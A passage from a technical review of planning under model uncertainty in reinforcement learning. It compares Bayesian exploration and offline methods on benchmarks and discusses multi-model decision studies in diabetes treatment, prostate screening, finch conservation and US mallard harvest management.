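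With ten policies for the data centre, only about half the runs had identified the best one after 10,000 trials. The other runs recommended policies that were almost as good. Finding the best policy took longer in larger sets because they contained more near-ties. A planner choosing the size of the set therefore has to weigh better coverage against a longer search.

Few operators of a real system could run ten thousand trials, which amount to a million steps, with a fresh start for each trial. The search is slow partly because it uses only total rewards and ignores the observed transitions. In the data-centre model, about half the steps show whether the controls worked as intended. After ten trials, an operator who counted these outcomes could estimate the effectiveness of the cooling, which ranges from 0.5 to 0.9, with a standard error of roughly 0.02. A posterior over the two unknown parameters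 would use this information, and the operator could re-score all ten policies under it without trying each one.

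## Simulation experiments with agents that keep learning

In the previous experiments, planners chose their policies before the run. An agent that keeps learning is harder to evaluate because its score depends on its posterior as well as on how it plans. In small problems the agent can compute the posterior exactly, so a test compares only the planning methods. In larger problems a neural network usually has to approximate the posterior, so a poor score can come from either the approximation or the planning.

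### Small problems with an exact posterior

Ma and Lee compared EUBRL, which weighs estimated rewards against remaining uncertainty, with posterior sampling and several exploration bonuses. One task, Loop, has two five-step loops that share a starting state. One loop gives a reward of 1 per lap and the other gives 2, but a single wrong action in the better loop sends the agent back to the start. Over 1,000 steps, an agent that knew the model would collect a total reward of 400, and one that stayed in the worse loop would collect 200. In another task, Chain, the agent moves along five states towards a reward at the far end, and its actions sometimes have the opposite of the intended effect.

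The table shows total reward over 1,000 steps, averaged over 500 runs, with standard errors in brackets where the paper gives a single figure. RMAX treats every action as earning the largest possible reward until the agent has tried it a set number of times.

| Method | Chain | Loop |
|---|---|---|
| Mean model, no bonus | 3,078 (49) | 233 (3.4) |
| RMAX | 3,090 (36) | 394 (0) |
| Posterior sampling | 3,158 (31) | 377 (1) |
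| Kolter and Ng's bonus | 3,430 | 386 (0) |
| Bonus of 1/√n | 3,462 | not tested |
| Bonus based on posterior variance | 3,465 | not tested |
| EUBRL | 3,473 (16) | 395 (0.04) |

The mean model's score of 233 in Loop is what we would expect if about one run in six found the better loop and the rest stayed in the worse one. That split would give a standard error of 3.3, close to the reported 3.4. An agent that plans in the mean model and finds the smaller reward first has little reason to look further.

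In Chain, EUBRL's lead over the two bonuses ranked just below it is smaller than its own standard error. The bonus of 1/√n did only slightly better than Kolter and Ng's, which shrinks faster and can in theory leave an agent stuck with an inferior action forever. That weakness seems to have made little difference over 1,000 steps. BEETLE, an older method that approximates the Bayes-optimal policy directly, earned only 1,754. This is weak evidence against the method, because a Bayes-optimal policy maximises average reward over its prior, and Chain is only one of the models a broad prior covers.

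Ma and Lee gave the Bayesian methods the same prior and tuned the weight on exploration separately for each method that has one. They searched for a prior that worked well, allowing Dirichlet parameters as low as 10⁻⁸ per next state, although they kept posterior sampling at 10⁻³ or above to avoid numerical problems. With a parameter of 10⁻⁸, one observed transition makes the agent practically certain that the same action will always have the same result. That works well in Loop, where nothing is random, but few people would believe this about an unfamiliar system. The scores therefore show what each method can do with a prior that suits the task, and someone managing a single real system has no practice runs in which to find such a prior.

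Two harder tasks had 20 runs per setting, and a run counted as a success only if the agent matched the optimal policy exactly in consecutive episodes. In DeepSea, the agent crosses an N × N grid and finds the treasure only if it moves right at every step. An agent choosing at random in a 20 × 20 grid would succeed about once in a million episodes. Most methods solved the version without randomness, but posterior sampling did worse as the grid grew. Ma and Lee attribute this to redrawing the model too often, which causes unnecessary exploration. In the random version, where some moves fail and the rewards are noisy, EUBRL with a prior that encouraged more exploration succeeded in every run.

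LazyChain starts the agent in the middle of a long chain where every move gives a reward of −1. The reward at the left end only just offsets the penalties for getting there, while the reward at the right end exceeds them. EUBRL again did best. It needed fewer steps and succeeded more often when all states shared one Dirichlet distribution for the effects of moving than when each state had its own. This directly supports the earlier point about independent rows. When actions work the same way everywhere, a prior that links the rows lets the agent apply evidence from one state to all the others.

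### How a neural network learns a belief

de Vries, He and colleagues (2026), in *VariBASed*, train a network to produce the belief itself. The network processes each action, reward and new state in turn and updates a running summary of the history. From this summary it computes a mean and a variance for each of 32 numbers. One random draw of the 32 numbers serves as a code for one model, and further networks use the code to predict rewards and next states.

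Training adjusts the networks so that codes drawn from the belief predict the observed transitions well. It also adds a penalty when the belief moves away from an earlier belief, so the belief should change only as far as the data justify. The agent trains on many randomly generated tasks, and the task generator takes the place of the prior.

When the agent has to act, the planner starts simulated futures, called particles, from the current state and belief. Each particle simulates an action, predicts the result and updates its own copy of the belief as if the result were real. The planner then duplicates the promising particles and drops the poor ones, and the first actions of the remaining particles determine what the agent does. Because beliefs change inside the simulation, the planner can take into account the information an action would provide. The planner's choices also serve as training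 targets for the network that proposes actions.

de Vries and colleagues tested the agent on two problems with 30 training runs per setting. In one, it searches an open grid for a hidden goal over six episodes of ten steps. In the example they show, the agent spends most of its time at the goal by the fifth and sixth episodes. More planning clearly helped here. However, the largest budget looked four steps ahead with 32 particles and the smallest one step ahead with 8, so the test can't separate the effect of depth from that of the number of particles.

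In the other problem, the agent has 20 tries to find high values of an unknown function. More particles slightly lowered its performance. De Vries and colleagues suspect that planning with few particles adds noise, which makes the training data more varied. If so, the result reflects the effect of particle count on training more than its effect on the quality of decisions under a given belief.

The only competing method was a recurrent network without planning, which failed to learn either task, possibly because it was poorly tuned. The experiments therefore show that the new agent can adapt, but not that it adapts because of its explicit belief. Most agents needed no more than a few hours of training on one consumer graphics card.

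### Adapting a policy after deployment

Offline learning trains a policy on logged data, with no further access to the system until deployment. The methods below all use D4RL, a benchmark with logs from three simulated robots called Hopper, HalfCheetah and Walker2d. The logged behaviour ranges from random movement to expert control. A score of 0 corresponds to random actions and 100 to a well-trained policy.

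*Reflect-then-Plan* (Jeong, Wang and colleagues, 2025) adds planning to a policy already trained with another method. Its planner, RefPlan, also uses a network that turns the history into a belief over codes. At every step, RefPlan draws up to 16 codes and uses each to simulate several short plans based on the trained policy's suggestions. It averages the plans for each code, giving more weight to those with higher predicted returns, then averages the results across codes.

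The comparison method, LOOP, plans in a similar way but does not update a belief from experience. The table shows the paper's scores averaged over 15 datasets for each of five trained policies, with three runs per dataset.

| Trained policy | No planning | LOOP | RefPlan |
|---|---|---|---|
| CQL | 67.6 | 72.3 | 75.0 |
| EDAC | 76.4 | 79.0 | 81.4 |
| MOPO | 64.8 | 66.3 | 71.4 |
| COMBO | 70.9 | 70.3 | 77.6 |
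| MAPLE | 63.6 | 69.8 | 72.2 |

Averaged over all five, LOOP adds 2.9 points and RefPlan another 4.0. MAPLE's policy already uses memory, and it gained from planning as well.

Part of the second gain may come from extra simulations rather than the belief, since RefPlan can use up to 16 times as many as LOOP. Jeong and colleagues therefore repeated six comparisons with LOOP's budget raised to match. The two methods were then nearly equal in Hopper, while RefPlan led by about 1 and 4 points in HalfCheetah. It led by 10 points in one Walker2d dataset, but LOOP's score there was 83.2 ± 8.8.

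Tuning may also have favoured RefPlan. The grid search covered 240 combinations of planner settings for RefPlan but only 60 for LOOP, since LOOP doesn't draw codes. If the same runs were used to select and score the settings, both methods' best scores are biased upward, RefPlan's probably more so. With only three runs per score, the difference in bias may not be negligible.

Adaptation should matter more when the agent meets conditions that are rare in its data. Jeong and colleagues trained policies on fairly good behaviour and started the robots in states taken from random behaviour. Over nine combinations of policy and robot, the average score was 65.8 without planning, 77.8 with LOOP and 81.4 with RefPlan, so planning without a belief supplied about three quarters of the improvement. They also changed the HalfCheetah environment itself, where higher returns are better:

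| Change | No planning | LOOP | RefPlan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disabled joint | 5,295 | 6,088 | 6,190 |
| Hill | 327 | 950 | 1,224 |
| Gentle slope | 1,087 | 2,363 | 2,435 |
| Steep slope | 2,123 | 3,245 | 6,238 |
| Uneven field | 1,205 | 2,774 | 3,345 |

RefPlan did best each time, but its lead over LOOP was only 2 to 3 per cent on the gentle slope and with the disabled joint.

A direct test of adaptation would compare RefPlan with a copy that averages over the same codes but keeps its belief fixed during the run. Jeong and colleagues did not run this test, but they did vary the number of codes and found that performance generally improved with more. However, the grid search selected a single code in 16 of the 75 combinations of policy and dataset, so averaging over codes did not always help.

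RefPlan is also some way from Bayes-optimal planning. As de Vries and colleagues point out, its belief changes with real observations but not inside the simulated futures. Like posterior sampling, it therefore gives no value to information it could collect. RefPlan also averages plans across models, so if a robot should pass an obstacle on the left in one model and on the right in another, the average plan leads straight into it. A planner that averaged each plan's value across models instead would reject that plan. Jeong and colleagues acknowledge that a different sampling method may be better when there are several distinct good plans.

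The method is fast enough for many uses. On one graphics card, it makes about 53 decisions a second when it draws four codes and looks four steps ahead. At the reported speeds, training its belief and prediction networks takes at most about five hours.

### Averaging over models during training

Two newer methods train with several models but deploy a memoryless policy. Because this policy does not update a belief over models during deployment, all of the methods' benefit must come from better training.

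Lin and colleagues' method, PSPO, trains ten networks to predict transitions and then draws from them to create artificial experience. It gives a network more weight if the network's predictions are consistent with the algorithm's current value estimates, which depend on the earlier weights. How well a network predicts the logged data does not affect its weight.

PSPO averaged 91.2 across 18 D4RL datasets with four runs each, compared with 88.2 for PMDB, the strongest earlier method in the comparison. The reported p-value of 0.029 is one-sided, and a two-sided test would give about 0.06. PSPO takes 112 milliseconds per training iteration, or about 62 hours for two million iterations. TD3+BC, a simple method that doesn't model the transitions, takes 7 milliseconds per iteration.

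*Regularized Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Hybrid Bayesian Belief* (Lin, Wang and Zheng, 2026) presents PhyB, a method with a more cautious rule. For each state and action, PhyB takes ten networks, keeps the five that predict the lowest future value, and gives the lowest predictions the most weight. This resembles the nested tail average described earlier, but PhyB does not learn during the run. It averaged 91.0 on the same 18 datasets, again with four runs each.

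Both papers test what the mixture of models contributes, and their results differ. When Lin, Wang and Zheng replaced the weighted average with a single model from the cautious five, the average score over 12 datasets fell from 103.1 to 92.0, the clearest evidence here that averaging over models in training helps. In PSPO, by contrast, giving all ten networks equal weight lowered scores in HalfCheetah by 4 to 19 per cent. PSPO's usual weights there are so uneven that, by a standard entropy-based measure, they are equivalent to using only 1.3 to 2 networks, so its advantage in HalfCheetah came from relying mostly on one or two networks.

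PhyB also did better on three datasets of good behaviour when it was less cautious, keeping all of five networks instead of choosing the most pessimistic five out of ten, which is its default. The mixture of models brought no clear benefit in a highly random currency-trading task, where PhyB scored 101.6 ± 3.7 and TD3+BC scored 100.4 ± 3.6.

Jeong and colleagues also tried their belief model in training, which partly links the two kinds of gain. On nine datasets, COMBO's policies averaged 85.9. Training them with the belief model lowered the average to 54.7, while keeping the original policies and using the belief model to plan after deployment raised it to 93.7. The loss in training may come from a poor fit between COMBO and this kind of model, so it does not show that averaging is useless in training.

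On the 15 datasets common to all three papers, PSPO averages 88.2 and PhyB 86.0, while RefPlan's best average is 81.4. RefPlan started from weaker policies, so this gap is not evidence that training matters more than adapting. A fairer test would add RefPlan's planner to a policy trained by PSPO or PhyB and measure the improvement.

The benchmark also gives a policy little opportunity to benefit from adapting, since it normally tests the policy in the environment that produced the logs. Ni, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *From Static Policies to Adaptive Priors in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, argue that this is the wrong standard when a policy will keep learning after deployment. They want offline training to produce an "adaptive policy prior", a starting policy that remembers what happens, still tries uncertain actions, and corrects itself when they fail. They worry that cautious training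 can make a good but rarely logged action so unlikely that the agent never finds out it is good.

The earlier two-round problem supports this argument, because trying the unknown option first and responding to the result earned more than always taking the known one. But the argument depends on the agent surviving its experiments. Ni and colleagues reply that an adaptive policy can remain averse to risk. Theirs is a position paper, so it does not settle how much immediate performance a policy should give up for the ability to adapt.

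### How rough the learned posteriors are

The weights or codes in these methods are called a belief or posterior, but they may differ greatly from what Bayes' rule would give. PSPO and PhyB each train their networks on the same log, starting every network from a different random point, to make the logged transitions as probable as possible. In a small problem, this removes all uncertainty. For the 11 machine-years in the first section, one of which ended in failure, every table fitted this way would give a failure probability of 1/11, whereas the Dirichlet posterior has a standard deviation of about 0.09.

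Large networks' predictions differ from one another, mainly where the data don't determine them. How much they differ depends on the networks' design and training, and all the networks can make the same mistake. The predictions of ten similar networks may therefore agree closely about a transition even when the log contains almost no information about it.

RefPlan's belief has a different weakness. The logs for each task come from one environment, so its network trains on only one set of transition probabilities, whereas VariBASeD's trains on many tasks. RefPlan's network can learn codes that help predict the rest of a trajectory, but its training doesn't ensure that the spread of codes matches the real uncertainty about the environment.

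Good scores don't show that these posteriors are accurate. PSPO favours networks that agree with its value estimates and PhyB favours those that predict low values, yet their average scores differ by only 0.2. Both methods limit how quickly the policy can change, and PSPO also penalises departures from the logged behaviour. Removing that penalty lowered PSPO's scores by 5 to 79 per cent, so much of its success may have little to do with its posterior. A poor score would be just as hard to interpret, because the networks, the planner or the training could be at fault.

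A test in which the exact posterior is available would help separate these causes. The hidden-goal grid is a good candidate because, if every tile is equally likely to be the goal at the start, the exact posterior is uniform over unvisited tiles until the agent finds the goal. Running the same planner once with this posterior and once with the network's belief would show how much the approximation reduces performance.

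## Studies built on medical and ecological data

The simulation experiments mostly used invented problems or standard benchmarks. Medical researchers have applied the same methods to models built from published research on patients, but they evaluate every policy only within those models. Wildlife managers have used the methods to choose real actions, so there is a record of what happened afterwards.

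### Two risk calculators for the same patients

People with type 2 diabetes have a high risk of stroke and heart disease. Drugs that lower blood pressure or improve cholesterol reduce this risk but have side effects, so doctors must decide which drugs to start and when. Two well-known calculators give conflicting estimates of the risk. One comes from the Framingham Heart Study (FHS) and the other from the American College of Cardiology and the American Heart Association (ACC/AHA).

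Steimle built one model around each calculator. The state consists of a patient's total cholesterol, "good" cholesterol and blood pressure, each at one of four levels, and which of six types of drug the patient already takes. This gives 4,096 states. The process ends in one of three further states, which are a stroke, a heart disease event and death from another cause. Each year for 20 years, starting at age 54, the doctor can add any of the remaining drugs, and the patient stays on every drug already started. The models differ only in the probabilities of a stroke or a heart disease event.

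The reward is the number of quality-adjusted life years (QALYs) before the first such event. A year without side effects counts as 1, and a year on medication counts as slightly less. Steimle gave each model a weight of 0.5 and computed a combined policy with WSU, the backward method described earlier. This took 11 seconds, compared with about 9 for solving a single model. The table shows QALYs gained per 1,000 patients relative to no treatment.

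| Patients and model | ACC/AHA policy | FHS policy | Combined policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men, ACC/AHA model | 695.9 | 561.5 | 679.3 |
| Men, FHS model | 1,788.9 | 1,880.5 | 1,841.4 |
| Men, average | 1,242.4 | 1,221.0 | 1,260.4 |
| Women, ACC/AHA model | 205.2 | −155.3 | 147.9 |
| Women, FHS model | 1,401.1 | 1,670.4 | 1,464.1 |
| Women, average | 803.1 | 757.5 | 806.0 |

The dissertation prints 1,211.0 as the FHS policy's average for men, but the two values above it average 1,221.0.

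The combined policy yields the most QALYs on average for both sexes. It beats the better single-model policy by 17.9 QALYs per 1,000 men, or about a week of healthy life per man, but by only 2.9 per 1,000 women, or about a day per woman. Women could lose more than that by relying on the wrong model. The FHS policy starts many of them on drugs early, and if the ACC/AHA model is right, the side effects leave these women worse off than no treatment would.

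Steimle chose equal weights to represent a lack of evidence rather than computing them from data, so it matters whether the result holds for other weights. For men, the combined policy has the highest average of the three whenever the FHS model's weight is between 0.24 and 0.75. For women, the range is only 0.48 to 0.60, so the policy's small advantage is clearly sensitive to the choice of weights, though a planner with different weights could compute a new combined policy.

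The table also leaves out the mean model. Steimle reports that the combined policy only slightly outperformed the mean model's policy, so a doctor could get most of the benefit by averaging the two calculators. One likely reason is that a single patient's history provides little evidence about which calculator is right. Suppose the yearly risk is 2 per cent under one calculator and 3 per cent under the other. After ten years without a stroke or heart disease event, the weight of the lower-risk model rises only from 0.50 to 0.53. An event would be stronger evidence, but it ends the process. A health service that pooled thousands of patients' records would learn much faster, but this MDP follows one patient at a time.

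For women, the policy chosen by worst-case planning depends on whether outcomes are measured as total QALYs or as gains over no treatment. Under the FHS policy, women have fewer total QALYs in the FHS model than in the ACC/AHA model. A planner who maximises the lowest total therefore picks the FHS policy, even though it does harm if the ACC/AHA model is right. A planner who maximises the lowest gain over no treatment instead picks the ACC/AHA policy, because 205.2 is the highest gain possible in the model where gains are smallest. The choice changes because the value of no treatment differs between the models. Rankings by average value or by regret are the same for either measure, because subtracting the same amount from every policy within a model does not change them.

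The later article by Steimle and colleagues also includes several models of how the disease develops, so its figures may differ from these.

### How often a policy is best

Two models cannot represent all the uncertainty about a treatment. Health economists often use probabilistic sensitivity analysis, in which they repeatedly draw every uncertain parameter from a distribution and recalculate the results. They can score every option in every draw when choosing between a few treatments, but a sequential problem usually has far too many policies for that.

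Chen, Ayer and Chhatwal (2017), in *Sensitivity Analysis in Sequential Decision Models*, get around this by solving the MDP again for each draw. Their method has four steps:

1. Find the optimal policy for the best estimates of the parameters. This is the baseline policy.
2. Draw a full set of parameters and find the optimal policy for it.
3. Compare the baseline policy's value under those parameters with the optimal value.
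4. After many draws, plot the share in which the baseline policy falls short by no more than a given percentage.

They call the plot a policy acceptability curve. An earlier conference abstract, *Probabilistic Sensitivity Analysis in Sequential Decision Models* (2015), illustrates the method with three HIV drugs and ten points at which a patient can switch between them. It counts 206 trillion possible treatment sequences, or 3³⁰, the number of ways to assign one of three drugs to each of 30 combinations of state and time. The baseline policy came within 20 per cent of the optimal net benefit in 85 per cent of 10,000 draws. That percentage does not show how far short the policy fell in the other 15 per cent.

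The abstract also describes varying one parameter at a time and counting how often the optimal policy stays exactly the same. This shows which parameters affect the recommended actions, but a change of action in one rarely visited state counts as much as a completely different treatment plan. A parameter can therefore look important even when errors in it barely reduce the expected reward.

The policy that is optimal in the most posterior draws need not have the highest mean value, because counting those draws ignores how much worse the policy does in the others. Suppose treatment A yields 10 in 60 per cent of draws and 4 in the rest, treatment B yields 4 when A yields 10 and 10 when A yields 4, and treatment C always yields 9. A is optimal most often and C never is, but C has the highest mean, at 9, compared with 7.6 for A and 6.4 for B.

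In a similar example from the diabetes study, with equal weights, each single-model policy is optimal in half of the cases. The combined policy is optimal in none of them but has the highest average.

Allowing some tolerance helps but doesn't remove the problem. For women, the ACC/AHA policy's gain over no treatment is within 20 per cent of the optimum in both models, so its acceptability at that tolerance is 100 per cent. The combined policy's gain falls 28 per cent short in the ACC/AHA model, so its acceptability is only 50 per cent, even though its average gain is slightly higher. The percentages also depend on whether they are calculated from the gain over no treatment or from total QALYs. Total QALYs exceed 15,000 per 1,000 women, and on that measure even no treatment is within 20 per cent of the optimum in both models.

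An acceptability curve is therefore more useful for judging confidence in a policy than for choosing one. For problems that involve costs, Chen and colleagues also plot a frontier that shows the most cost-effective policy at each price a decision-maker would pay for a unit of health, and the confidence in that policy.

### Prostate screening under three published models

Screening for prostate cancer with a blood test for prostate-specific antigen (PSA) finds some dangerous cancers early, but it also leads to treatment of slow-growing cancers that would never have caused symptoms. Five randomised trials have compared screening with no screening, but departures from the protocols and missing data make their results hard to interpret, so researchers also rely on models.

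In *Optimal healthcare decision making under multiple mathematical models* (2018), Bertsimas, Silberholz and Trikalinos looked for prostate cancer screening strategies that do well in three published models, which they call G, U and Z. A strategy specifies the ages at which screening starts and stops, whether men take the test every year or every two years, and the PSA level that counts as positive in each five-year age band. They required this level to stay the same or rise with age, which leaves 10.4 million strategies, and explored these with a local search.

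They calculated two scores for each strategy: its average gain in quality-adjusted life expectancy across the three models, and its gain in the least favourable model. The search found 64 strategies for which no other strategy was better on both scores. The table shows gains in months compared with no screening. Some averages differ slightly from those calculated from the rounded figures.

| Strategy | Model G | Model U | Model Z | Average |
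|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best in model G | 0.5 | 1.7 | 5.4 | 2.6 |
| Best in model U | −0.2 | 4.8 | 5.8 | 3.5 |
| Best in model Z | 0.2 | 1.6 | 6.7 | 2.8 |
| Compromise between the two scores | 0.4 | 3.7 | 5.8 | 3.3 |
| Highest average | 0.1 | 4.7 | 6.1 | 3.6 |

Compared with the best strategy for model G, the compromise strategy loses only 0.1 months in model G and gains 2.0 months in model U. A planner who considered only the worst case would still choose the best strategy for model G, because all 64 strategies score lowest in that model.

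The study also tested 22 strategies that experts had proposed in earlier papers. For each, the search found a strategy that did at least as well in the least favourable model and gained at least 0.5 months more on average, so choosing only among the experts' strategies would mean a substantial loss. The experts' strategies were fairly dependable, though. All 22 remained better than no screening in 80 tests that each varied one of the models' parameters, while 11 of the 64 strategies from the search failed at least one test.

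Assumptions about quality of life also mattered. When the researchers repeated the search with the values least favourable to screening, the highest average gain fell from 3.6 months to about 2.0. With those values, 18 of the experts' 22 strategies did worse than no screening in model G.

Equal weights suggest that the three models are independent sources of evidence, but the same team developed U and Z. Both models assume that every man attends every screening, and neither includes cancers that doctors detect without screening or the option of monitoring a cancer instead of treating it. The two models may therefore share errors. Giving G half the weight and the others a quarter each would not change which strategy in the table has the highest average, because the scores in G differ by less than a month. When Bertsimas and colleagues rescaled the scores so that each model's maximum was 1,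 which gives G more influence, they found a smaller and more uniform set of good strategies. They present the study as a demonstration of the method and say their results cannot guide public health decisions.

### What it would be worth to know the right model

The medical studies also allow an estimate of how much a planner would gain by learning which model is right. As before, the gain is at most the gap between a policy's average value and the average of the models' optimal values. Steimle calculated this gap for diabetes. It can also be calculated for prostate screening, where the best scores in the three models average 4.0 months. The table converts the results to quality-adjusted days per person.

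| Study | Gain from combining models, against the best single-model policy | Largest possible gain from knowing the right model |
|---|---|---|
| Diabetes, men | 7 days | 10 days |
| Diabetes, women | 1 day | 48 days |
| Prostate screening | 5 days | 11 days |

For women with diabetes, the possible gain from knowing the right model is at most 48 days, about 45 times the gain from combining the two calculators. A study of cardiovascular risk in women could therefore be much more useful than further work on how to combine them. The actual benefit would be smaller than 48 days if WSU missed a better policy, and no real study would settle the question at once and with certainty.

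These figures depend on the assumption that one of the listed models is true. They don't include the benefit of discovering that all the models are wrong, which could be larger. The prostate figures also rely on a local search that may have missed the best strategy in some models.

### Planning for a hidden model in conservation

Doctors can learn about a drug from thousands of patients, but a conservation manager may have only one population to observe. Chadès and colleagues proved that planning with a hidden model is PSPACE-complete and applied such planning to the Gouldian finch, a threatened bird of northern Australia. In one version of the problem, managers can do nothing, change fire and grazing practices, control feral cats or put up nest boxes. They can see whether the population is doing well but don't know which of four models correctly describes the effects of these actions.

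Learning which model is right might be slow. Suppose that each year cat control restores a struggling bird population with probability 0.6 in one model and 0.2 in another, and that the two models start with equal weights. If the population recovers in the first year, the weight of the first model rises to 0.75. If it doesn't, the weight falls to 0.33, and it takes three failures in a row to bring it down to 0.11, by which time the birds may be gone.

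A planner who solves the Bayes-adaptive MDP values the information gained from cat control only if there would still be time to act on it. Chadès and colleagues showed that such planning is possible in small cases, but they did not test the resulting policy on real finches, so their study does not show whether it would save birds.

### Mallard hunting in North America

Managers have used several weighted models to regulate duck hunting in the United States. The U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service's *Adaptive Harvest Management* (2024) describes the programme, which began in 1995. Each year the Service chooses a closed, restrictive, moderate or liberal season. In the Mississippi Flyway, one of four migration regions, a restrictive season lasts 30 days with a limit of three ducks a day, and a liberal season lasts 60 days with a limit of six.

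The original models for mallards in the middle of the continent differed on whether hunting deaths add to natural deaths or are offset by fewer deaths from other causes, and on how strongly reproduction declines as the population grows. Two answers to each question gave four models, which started with equal weights. Each year the Service compared the models' predictions with the new population survey and raised the weights of those that had predicted well. Over the following decade or so, the weights shifted strongly towards the models with a weak decline in reproduction, and less clearly towards those in which hunting deaths add to natural ones.

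The Service has since replaced the four mid-continent models with a single population model that treats both questions as matters of degree. The U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service's *Adaptive Harvest Management Hunting Season Report 2024* already used this model. The model combines survey counts with records of banded birds to produce a posterior over the strength of each effect. The Service therefore no longer has to assume that one of four fixed models is true, although the new model's form could still be wrong.

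The Service learns from new data, but it calculated its current plan for these mallards, for 2025, with a fixed posterior. Like any such plan, it ignores the value of the information each season would produce. Ecologists call this passive adaptive management, as opposed to the active kind that Chadès and colleagues studied. The plan gives the best season for each combination of mallard numbers, pond numbers and the previous year's season. Ponds matter because ducks breed better in wet years. The Service's general description of the programme mentions strategies that depend on the model weights, but even those would have to be calculated using predictions of how the weights will change to include the value of learning.

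The 2024 survey estimated 6.61 million mid-continent mallards and 5.16 million ponds. The table shows what the 2025 plan prescribes when there are about 5.25 million ponds and the previous season was liberal. The plan lists mallard numbers in steps of 250,000.

| Mid-continent mallards | Season for 2025 | Expected share of adult males that hunters kill |
|---|---|---|
| 3.75 million or fewer | Closed | 0.9% |
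| 4 to 4.75 million | Restrictive | 5.5% |
| 5 million | Moderate | 9.4% |
| 5.25 million or more | Liberal | 11.1% |

When there are 6 million mallards or more, the plan prescribes a liberal season at every pond count it lists. Population estimates from 1992 to 2024 never fell below 6.2 million, so the prescription was a liberal season.

This stability has limited what the programme can learn. The Service has harvest data from liberal seasons since 1998, but no experience yet with the current moderate and restrictive ones, so it estimates harvest rates for those by rescaling its original predictions. Harvest rates vary somewhat from year to year even under the same rules, which provides some evidence about the effect of hunting, but much less than deliberate changes would.

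This may or may not matter. If a liberal season is best under every plausible model, more precise knowledge would not change the decision, and experiments would only reduce the harvest. If hunting reduces the population more than the model suggests, a long run of similar seasons is a poor way to find out. Even a deliberate experiment with one moderate season might reveal little, because its expected harvest rate is only 1.7 percentage points below that of a liberal season, and the standard deviations of the two predictions are 2.1 and 1.6 points.

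A rule change in 2002 provided some evidence. The U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service allowed hunting seasons to open about a week earlier and close about a week later, which an earlier analysis had predicted would raise the harvest rate by about 2 percentage points. After two decades of data, the estimated increase was 0.4 points, with a standard deviation of 0.6. The Service warns that a reliable answer would require controls and random assignment, since other conditions also changed over those years.

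The programme as a whole has no control group either, so we cannot tell from its record how many ducks or hunting days the new method added. The record does show that an agency can keep updating its models and using them to set regulations for three decades.

The Service now sets each hunting season in the autumn of the year before, without waiting for the next spring's survey. Its simulations comparing the two schedules suggested that this would make little difference to the results. The simulations measure the value of having the latest count, but not how much it would help to know the true effect of hunting.

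The programme has continued with few changes to the seasons. The liberal season was prescribed in all four flyways for 2025, and Outdoor News (2026) reported that the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service was expected to recommend the same for 2026–27. In 2026 the Service adopted a rule to authorise hunting through a memorandum every three years, but it will still decide harvest levels each year.

*Waterfowl Season Outlook*, from the wetlands conservation group Ducks Unlimited, forecasts liberal hunting seasons again in 2027–28. It reports that many panellists blame drought and habitat loss for falling duck numbers and deny that current hunting rules are responsible. Pond numbers vary widely from year to year, so the data can show clearly how water affects ducks. The data are weaker evidence about hunting, because the rules have barely changed since the late 1990s.
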